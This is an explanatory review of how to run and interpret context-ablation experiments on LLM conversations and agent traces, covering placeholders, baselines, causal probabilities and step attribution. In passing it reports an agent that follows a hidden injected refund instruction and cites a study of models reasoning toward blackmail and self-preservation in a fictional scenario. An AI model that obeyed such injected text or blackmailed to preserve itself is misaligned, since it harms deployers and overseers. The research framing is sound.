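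The fresh baselines may be one reason for these larger gains. Another is that the models were mostly weaker than the five that Li and colleagues tested, and so had more errors to avoid. The instructions also differed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* required every reply to end with either a number or a statement that the model needed more information, which may have encouraged Mistral-7B to keep asking for more. Replaying all 2,973 conversations unedited would show how much of the difference comes from the baseline.

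### Placeholders as long as the answers

Replacing an answer with "Acknowledged" also shortens the history. To test whether the shorter history explains the gain, Li and colleagues chose ten conversations for each combination of model and task before seeing any results with longer placeholders. They obtained valid scores in 264 of the 300 conversations for all three versions: one with the original answers, one with a single "Acknowledged" in place of each answer, and one with "Acknowledged" repeated to match each answer's word count.

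The short placeholders raised the score by 0.069 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.115) and the long ones by 0.068 (0.027 to 0.110). If the gain had come mainly from a shorter history, the long placeholders should have removed most of it. The pattern across tasks also resembled the earlier results, with a gain of 0.260 on tool calls when the placeholders were long.

The test is less precise than the near-identical averages suggest. The interval for the difference between long and short placeholders runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so the data are compatible with a length effect of 0.03, which is larger than the whole gain of 0.027 across all conversations. The test therefore shows that the content of the earlier answers mattered in these 264 conversations, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. The conversations were also short, with fewer than five replaced answers on average, so the result is weak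 evidence about chats that run to hundreds of messages.

Lin and colleagues used a stricter length control with Qwen3-8B. They filled the space of each earlier answer with varied acknowledgements, such as "Noted" and "The input has been received", and cut the text to exactly the same number of tokens, not just words. Instead of scoring new answers, they measured the model's predictions for the next token. Let q be these predictions when the model has read the whole problem in one message, and p its predictions after a conversation. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

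D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)],

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The influence of the earlier answers is then

D(with the earlier answers) − D(with placeholders of equal length).

The measure was positive on average, so the earlier answers had moved the model's predictions away from those it makes when it reads the complete problem. Both versions were the same length, so length can't be the reason. The measure doesn't count errors, but predictions closer to those for the complete problem are probably better, because this model solved 90% of the problems when it got them whole and 66% when it got them in pieces.

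### Replacing one answer at a time

To find out which earlier answers matter, Li and colleagues used Turn Surgery, which replaces one answer at a time and has the model regenerate all the later ones. They applied it only to conversations that had gone badly. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this meant that the model had succeeded in FULL but failed in SHARDED. For captions and summaries, it meant that the model's score had fallen by at least 0.10. From the 977 conversations that qualified, they took up to eight for each combination of model and task. These 237 conversations yielded 1,440 valid edits.

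An edit raised the score by an average of 0.148 when each conversation counted equally and 0.110 when each edit counted equally. The first average is higher because the edits helped more in conversations with few answers. With each conversation counted equally, 31.5% of the edits improved the final score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

A positive average was to be expected even if the edits had no effect, again because of regression to the mean. The 157 conversations with right-or-wrong tasks all started with a score of 0, so their scores could not fall, and any lucky new answer counted as an improvement. All the harmful edits therefore come from captions and summaries. This is why the average needs to be measured against an unedited replay. Harm could then also show up in the right-or-wrong tasks, because an edited version that failed would count as worse if the unedited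 replay succeeded.

#### Why "at least one helpful edit" is a weak result

In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. This figure is easy to misread because each conversation had about six chances to produce such an edit. If each edit has a 10% chance of being followed by a lucky improvement, the chance of at least one in six edits is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. At 15%, it would be 62%, almost the reported figure. This calculation assumes the same odds in every conversation. If some conversations almost never improve by chance, the share with at least one improvement will be lower for the same average chance per edit, but still well above the chance for a single edit.

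The 63.7% also combines two different groups. In the right-or-wrong tasks, 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%) had an edit that turned failure into success, which is close to what six tries with a 10% chance each would give. The other 80 conversations were about captions and summaries, and 75 of them (94%) had an edit that raised the score. Caption scores depend on word overlap with reference captions, so even a harmless rewording can move them up or down. If half of all rewordings raised the score slightly, 98% of conversations would have at least one improvement in six tries. Li and colleagues checked whether tiny changes were responsible by ignoring those of 0.01 or less, which removed only three conversations from the count. Most therefore had at least one larger improvement, but chance can produce those too.

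#### Edits that give later answers another chance

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a related problem in finding the step where an agent went wrong. In one example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If an experimenter repeats the harmless order lookup and lets the agent continue from there, the agent also makes the decision again, and this time it may refuse. The lookup will then seem to have caused the refund, although repeating it only gave the agent another chance to decide.

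Shah deals with this by repeating each step many times without editing anything, to find the last step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome. The same reasoning applies to conversations, because when the experimenter replaces the first of six answers, the model also generates the next five again, and any of them could be better by luck.

If luck were the main reason for the improvements, edits followed by many regenerated answers should have helped more often than edits near the end. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.005) between an edit's effect and the number of user messages after it. Edits earlier in a conversation did slightly better, but the correlation with relative position was also weak (−0.139). These results don't rule out luck, since one new answer at the end may be enough to get a lucky result. They show that an experimenter can't find the harmful answers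 just by looking at the most recent ones.

Of the 151 conversations with a helpful edit, 100 had more than one, but several edits can fix the same failure. If the model fails only when two earlier answers are both bad, replacing either one fixes the result, and both edits get full credit. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the steps in many different orders and averages how much each one changes the outcome. In a simulated failure that required two bad steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly their true joint effect of 0.91. Applying it to conversations would require replacing answers in combination as well as one at a time.

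#### Whether the same edit works again

To check whether the effects were repeatable, Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature 0. In 43 cases (71.7%), all three runs had the same kind of result (better than the recording, worse, or unchanged). In each of the other 17, two of the three runs agreed.

The researchers chose the edits for their large effects in the first run, so some of those effects were probably lucky and would be expected to shrink when repeated. The 43 consistent results are reassuring on that point, but they don't show that the edits were responsible. If the recorded failure was bad luck and the model usually succeeds from the same history, even an edit that does nothing can look helpful in every run. Repeating the edited run shows how stable the new outcome is, but replaying the unedited conversation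 as well is necessary to show whether the edit caused it.

The 17 changes also show how much randomness remains at temperature 0. An application that used one edited run to decide whether to keep or delete an answer would sometimes have made the opposite choice after a second run.

### Measurements inside the model

Qwen3-14B is an open model, so Li and colleagues could examine its internal state, the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. They measured how far an edit shifted this state at the user's later messages, which were the same in both versions. In 46 conversations that had both kinds of edit, helpful edits caused slightly larger shifts than edits that left the score unchanged. This is partly expected, since a different final answer has to come from a different state. They then restored the original state at one layer to see whether the benefit of the edit would disappear.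 For captions, two separate groups of conversations gave results in the same direction at 29 of 40 layers, but the effect in the second group could not be distinguished from zero. The amount of attention the model gave to an answer before the edit did not predict whether replacing it would help. A shift of attention between earlier answers was significant only for tool calls, and the overall size of the change in state was significant only for Python functions. No measurement identified the harmful answers in all the tasks tested.

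## When the comparison supports a causal claim

In a context ablation, the experimenter controls what the model reads. Every conversation goes through both conditions, so neither condition has harder questions. If the error rates still differ after enough runs, the edit to the context caused the difference. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of how the model works.

Statisticians write such effects as potential outcomes. For conversation i, let Yᵢ(h) be 1 if the target answer is wrong when the model reads history h, and 0 if it is right. The effect of the removed text on that answer is

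Yᵢ(full) − Yᵢ(ablated).

In a medical trial, a patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees both outcomes. A language model can answer both lists in separate sessions, but each answer is normally a new random draw. The experimenter can estimate only the error probability eᵢ(h), which is the average of Yᵢ(h) over many draws, and from it the average effect over n conversations:

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [eᵢ(full) − eᵢ(ablated)].

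This average describes one edit, one model and one set of conversations. If errors fall by 5 percentage points after "Acknowledged" replaces the earlier answers, the drop is an effect of everything the replacement changed. Most people want to conclude more specifically that the model's earlier errors caused the later ones.

### From the edit to the errors

That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The conditions differ only in the history.
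2. The edit removes the errors and nothing else that matters.
3. The difference is larger than an unedited replay would produce.
4. The scorer doesn't know which condition an answer came from.
5. The model doesn't make the same error afresh without the history.

If one condition has an added instruction or a memory feature left on, the conditions differ in more than the history. Comparing the two prompts character by character catches most such differences. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* used prompts that were identical except for the passage under test, and also tested the procedure on passages whose effects were predictable. Removing a passage with no content changed accuracy by 3 points, which was within chance. Removing a planted false statement raised accuracy by 37 points, and removing a passage that contained the whole task and the correct database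 query lowered it by 45 points. Without tests like these, a finding of no effect might only mean that the procedure can't detect one.

Placeholders remove much more than errors, so the most direct control is a corrected history. Summaries are a weaker control because they shorten and restyle the earlier answers but keep most of the content. In the same paper, a model summarised the history faithfully without looking for mistakes. With these summaries, GPT-5.4-mini solved between 47.7% and 53.3% of the 107 database tasks in four runs, compared with 56.1% with full context and 69.2% with the assistant's answers omitted. Shortening the answers evidently wasn't enough to produce the gain from omission. This suggests that the gain came from removing their content, but that content includes guesses that were reasonable at the time as well as outright errors.

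Li and colleagues compared edits with unedited replays in 40 conversations that Qwen3-14B had handled badly. Replacing all the earlier answers raised the score by 0.358 more than an unedited replay (95% interval 0.215 to 0.510). Replacing one answer at a time raised it by 0.085 more on average (0.027 to 0.154). Of the 219 single replacements, 57 scored higher than the unedited replay, 35 scored lower and 127 scored the same. Regeneration alone therefore can't explain the improvement in these conversations. The result applies to one model and to conversations selected because they had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often earlier answers do harm in general.

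Unlike a scoring program with an answer key, a model judge might favour one condition if it can tell which answers came from it. Huang and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answers, which hides the condition only if the answers don't reveal it. An apology for earlier "garbage text" does reveal it, and unusual length may too. To test for this, the experimenter can have a separate judge guess which condition each answer came from. If it is right much more than half the time, the scoring isn't blind.

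Finally, an error may return even after its supposed source is removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Thought Branches*, in the written reasoning of models deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. When they removed a sentence and regenerated the rest, its idea often reappeared later, so a single removal understated the sentence's effect. They therefore kept regenerating until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts the sentence's "resilience". Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing their content had a relatively large effect. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference.

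A replaced error can also return in an answer regenerated before the target answer. Suppose an experimenter replaces "206 seats" in the concert conversation and regenerates the next answer, but the model miscounts the seats as 206 again. The error is then back in the context before the target answer, so an unchanged profit doesn't show that the error was harmless. The experimenter needs to check the regenerated answers as well as the final one.

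### Four claims that need different comparisons

| Claim | Conditions to compare |
|---|---|
| The history matters | Full context and everything deleted |
| The model's own answers matter | Its own answers and placeholders or filler, with the same user messages |
| The errors in its answers matter | Its own answers and the same answers with the errors corrected |
| It matters that the answers are marked as the model's own | The same text attributed to the model and to someone else |

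Deleting the whole conversation also deletes the facts the user supplied, so a change in the model's errors doesn't show that they depended on its earlier answers. If the earlier answers were logged from another model, deleting only those answers can show that the tested model's errors depend on answers in its context, but not that they depend on its own.

Correcting the errors replaces harmful text with text that may help. Adding a condition with filler separates the two effects:

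e(original) − e(corrected) = [e(original) − e(filler)] + [e(filler) − e(corrected)].

The first bracket is the harm done by the original answers, compared with irrelevant text. The second is the help that correct answers give. If only the second is large, the model mainly lacks correct results it could have used, and its mistakes do little damage.

An experimenter testing the effect of attribution has to keep the text the same and change only its stated author. *Who Flips?* (2026) did this by giving seven models an argument against their answer, either with no author named or with a clause saying that the model had produced it in an earlier session. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when the argument was supposedly their own, and the increase appeared in all seven.

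In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that attribution can also make a model stick to an answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model and then answered again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, the difference almost vanished (33.2% and 31.3%). Seeing the answer therefore mattered because it was presented as the model's own. But sticking to an answer isn't necessarily an error, since the researchers had set the difficulty so that the model's first choice would be right about three quarters of the time.

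*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they did correct when the same mistakes came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. However, moving a mistake from the model's output to its input changes the mistake's position and the task as well as its apparent author, so *Who Flips?* is the cleaner test of attribution. All three papers suggest that the label can matter, but they don't settle whether a model trusts itself more than it trusts the user, and the experiments with planted errors gave conflicting answers.

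### The average effect and the cause of one error

Suppose a model is wrong in 60% of conversations with the history and 20% without it. The average effect is 40 percentage points. A user looking at one wrong answer has a different question: would the model have got it right without the history? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of this the probability of necessity:

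PN = P(right without the history, given wrong with it).

It depends on how often the same conversation would go wrong under both conditions, which the two error rates don't reveal. They only set limits:

[e(full) − e(ablated)] / e(full) ≤ PN ≤ min[e(full), 1 − e(ablated)] / e(full).

The limits are easier to see with 100 conversations, of which 60 go wrong with the history and 20 without it. If the history never prevents an error, the 20 are all among the 60. The history is then responsible for the other 40, or exactly two thirds. If it does prevent some errors, fewer of the 60 would have gone wrong anyway:

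| Errors the history prevents | Errors that happen either way | Errors the history causes | Share of the 60 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 100% |

So the history causes at least two thirds of the errors, whether or not it prevents any. If it prevents none, it causes exactly two thirds. Tian and Pearl note that courts have used a similar calculation for diseases. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, it is more likely than not to have caused a given case among those exposed.

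The assumption will often be false for conversations, because earlier answers can contain results or drafts that the model needs. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example that shows how misleading the average can then be. Here are their numbers applied to two equally common kinds of request:

| Requests | Wrong with the history | Wrong without it |
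|---|---|---|
| New requests | 40% | 10% |
| Follow-ups | 10% | 80% |
| All | 25% | 45% |

The history lowers the error rate by 20 points on average, but it causes at least 30 of every 40 errors on new requests. Half of all requests are new, so the history causes at least 15 of the 25 errors per 100 requests, or 60%. A history that reduces errors overall can therefore cause most of the errors that remain. The overall rates alone would give a lower limit of zero, which is a good reason to report each kind of request separately.

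Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which here is the chance that adding the history would make a right answer wrong. In the example with error rates of 60% and 20%, 80 of every 100 conversations go right without the history. Adding it causes errors in 40 to 60 of those 80, so the probability is between 50% and 75%. Removal experiments start from errors, so they suit questions about necessity. Planting a mistake in a conversation that went well comes closer to testing sufficiency. A mistake can be sufficient without being necessary if the model would often have gone wrong for another reason.

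Running the model more often makes the error rates more precise but doesn't show which errors would have happened without the history. Using the same random numbers in both conditions gives each answer a definite counterpart. Suppose the model samples with the Gumbel method and has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, each a single token. Then a history that raises the probability of an error in a conversation never prevents an error there. If every conversation were like this, with an error rate of 60% with the history and 20% without it, the history would have caused exactly two thirds of the errors made with it. But another way of turning random numbers into tokens could keep all the probabilities the same and pair the answers differently, which would change this share. Whether the history caused a particular error therefore depends partly on how we define the same draw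 under another prompt, although how much the history raises the probability of an error in that conversation does not.

### When several answers share the blame

Suppose the wrong seat count (A₁) and the wrong takings (A₂) in the concert conversation can each contribute to a wrong profit. The table shows the chance of that error in two invented cases. In one, either mistake is enough to cause the error, and in the other it takes both.

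| Answers left in the history | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | 90% | 90% |
| A₁ only | 90% | 10% |
| A₂ only | 90% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

If either mistake is enough to cause the later error, removing one answer changes nothing, so testing them one at a time will make both seem harmless. If both are required, removing either answer lowers the error rate by 80 points, and adding the two effects gives twice the true total. The Shapley value, which Shah uses to divide the credit, assigns 40 points to each answer in both cases. This division is fair, but it doesn't show whether removing one answer would be enough.

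A second test replaces every earlier answer with a placeholder, then restores one answer at a time. Restoring one of the two mistaken answers raises the error rate by 80 points if either mistake is enough to cause the error, and by nothing if both are required. With six earlier answers, there are 64 possible combinations of kept and replaced answers. Removing each answer alone, restoring each alone, and running the versions with all answers and with only placeholders takes just 14 of them.

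Rolling regeneration also helps if A₂ merely copied its mistake from A₁, since the model may write a better A₂ once A₁ is replaced. Deleting A₁ alone may not remove its influence, because A₂ can preserve that influence even without openly repeating A₁. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option. They took reasoning that never mentioned the hint, deleted the hint from the prompt and let the model continue from part of that reasoning. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted option.

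Another difficult case arises when the model needs an earlier answer that contains an error. Suppose the user had written, "Subtract £400 from the figure you just gave me." Without A₂, the model can only guess which figure the user means. Imagine error rates of 70% with the original answer, 90% with a placeholder and 10% with a corrected answer. Removing the answer raises the error rate by 20 points, while correcting it lowers the rate by 60. Both results are right, because the model needs the answer but the mistake in it leads to errors. Only the comparison with the corrected answer tests whether the mistake causes later errors.

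Removing mistakes automatically while keeping everything else has proved difficult. *Agentic Context Management* describes a method that keeps only the user's requirements and the work judged correct. The method removed a planted false statement in 123 of 126 conversations, but it kept only 5 of the 66 passages that the models had written themselves, and none of the passages that had improved the final answer. An improvement after such an edit therefore can't be attributed to removing errors alone.

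### When the user would have reacted differently

In a replay, the user sends the same messages whatever the model has written. Let a be the recorded answers, a′ the edited ones, and u(a) the messages a user writes after reading a. The effect of the answers on a live conversation has two parts:

e(a, u(a)) − e(a′, u(a′)) = [e(a, u(a)) − e(a′, u(a))] + [e(a′, u(a)) − e(a′, u(a′))].

Replay measures the first bracket. The second is the effect that passes through the user, and it can have the opposite sign. Suppose the user notices the 206 and writes, "That should be 216." The correction stays in both replayed lists, and the final answer is wrong 20% of the time with the recorded answers and 12% with placeholders. If the model had written only "Acknowledged", the user would have had nothing to correct, and the model would have had to count the seats itself, perhaps getting the final answer wrong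 17% of the time. In replay, the recorded answers raise the error rate by 8 percentage points, but in live use they would raise it by only 3, because the mistake also prompted a helpful correction.

Whether the recorded user messages are the right ones to use depends on the question. They are if an application hides the earlier answers from the model just before one reply, because the user has still read those answers. They may become wrong if the application hides the answers at every turn, since each changed reply can change what the user writes next. They may also be wrong if the question is what would have happened had the model never given those answers. Some users would have stopped replying altogether, which a replay of recorded messages can't reproduce. Huang and colleagues found people in WildChat who gave up on a conversation and started a new one.

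An experiment from October 2026 shows how much can depend on the user's wording. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues recorded people playing the board game Othello with advice from GPT-5.5. They then changed one feature of a player's message and had the assistant answer again, with the same board and earlier conversation. For example, "What would you recommend now?" became "How did b7 turn out?"

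| Change to the player's message | Type of reply | Before | After | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From asking about the next move to asking about the last one | Describes the board | 16% | 94% | 32 |
| From asking about a particular move to asking for the best one | Names the best move | 46% | 94% | 149 |

The changes went in the same direction when three other models served as the assistant. Large shifts aren't surprising, since the rewritten messages ask for something different. But they mean that if an edited answer leads the user to ask a different question, the reply could change far more than it would from the edit alone. Li, Bianchi and colleagues call their causal claim narrow because it covers the assistant's next reply and not how well people later play without help. The replays also don't measure how much the assistant's answers change what people write, which is the first step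 in any effect that passes through the user.

A simulated user can respond to edited answers, but may not respond as a person would. The same researchers generated 270 conversations with simulated Othello players, who had examples of real messages to imitate. The odds that the assistant simply named the best move fell by more than half when real players thought aloud, but more than doubled when simulated players did. A simulation could get even the direction of a user-driven effect wrong. The most reliable test would randomly assign real users to a chat application that either shows the model its earlier answers or hides them.

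### Replaying the steps of an agent

With agents, the question is which step made a task fail. Reading the record of the run is a poor way to find out. On one benchmark, Shah reports, the best models identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that instead change a step, run the agent again from there and calculate

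effect of a step = result of the original run − result with the step removed or replaced.

C3, which is for teams of agents, holds fixed everything before a decision and samples other messages that one agent could have sent. Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow resemble Li and colleagues' Turn Surgery but define a responsible step differently.

| | Turn Surgery | Causal Agent Replay | CausalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
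| Change | Replaces an answer with a placeholder | Draws a step again from the same model, or edits it | Replaces a step with a proposed correction |
| What follows | The model rewrites later answers to recorded messages | The agent repeats all later steps many times | Software executes the later steps, or a model predicts the outcome |
| Evidence of responsibility | The final score changes | It is the last step where a new draw still changes the outcome | At least one of three corrections turns failure into success |

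Causal Agent Replay includes the unedited baseline, since resampling a step changes only the outcome of the random sampling. Shah also allows forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and switching to another model. Editing the history is the agent version of context ablation. Shah tested the attribution method on simulated runs with known causes, where it found the decisive step. The method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as sending an email, because a rerun would send it again. It measures a step's total effect, including everything that changes afterwards, and can't isolate the direct effect.

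*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) aims to repair failed runs. A model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in math, programming and two kinds of web research.

This rule is a lenient test of whether a step caused the failure. Suppose every corrected run has a 20% chance of succeeding, whichever step the model edits. At least one of three corrections will succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so about half of all steps will look responsible. The score doesn't compare this rate with the success rate of unedited reruns. A correction can also fix a failure that another step caused. In the concert conversation, rewriting the last answer with the right calculation would give £680, even though the original mistake was the seat count.

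Only the programming tasks had software that could execute the corrected run. In the other three sets, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted the outcome. On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a simpler method that had the model revise its whole answer repaired 80.3%. Most of these failures could therefore be repaired without locating a specific step, although CausalFlow made smaller changes.

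### A checklist

These questions apply both to reading a context ablation and to planning one.

- Which of the four claims is at stake, and do the two conditions isolate it?
- Do the prompts differ anywhere outside the edited text, including system messages, stored memories and hidden reasoning?
- Did the tested model write the earlier answers, or did they come from another model or the experimenter?
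- Does the baseline consist of new answers to the unedited history, for the same selected cases?
- Does the study report rescued and harmed cases, and separate new requests from follow-ups?
- Could the scorer tell which condition an answer came from?
- If the claim concerns a particular error, how often does that error recur without the earlier answer, and how often when the earlier answer is correct?
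- Did the experimenter remove the earlier answers together as well as one at a time?
- Would the user have written the same messages after the edited answers, and does the question require that?
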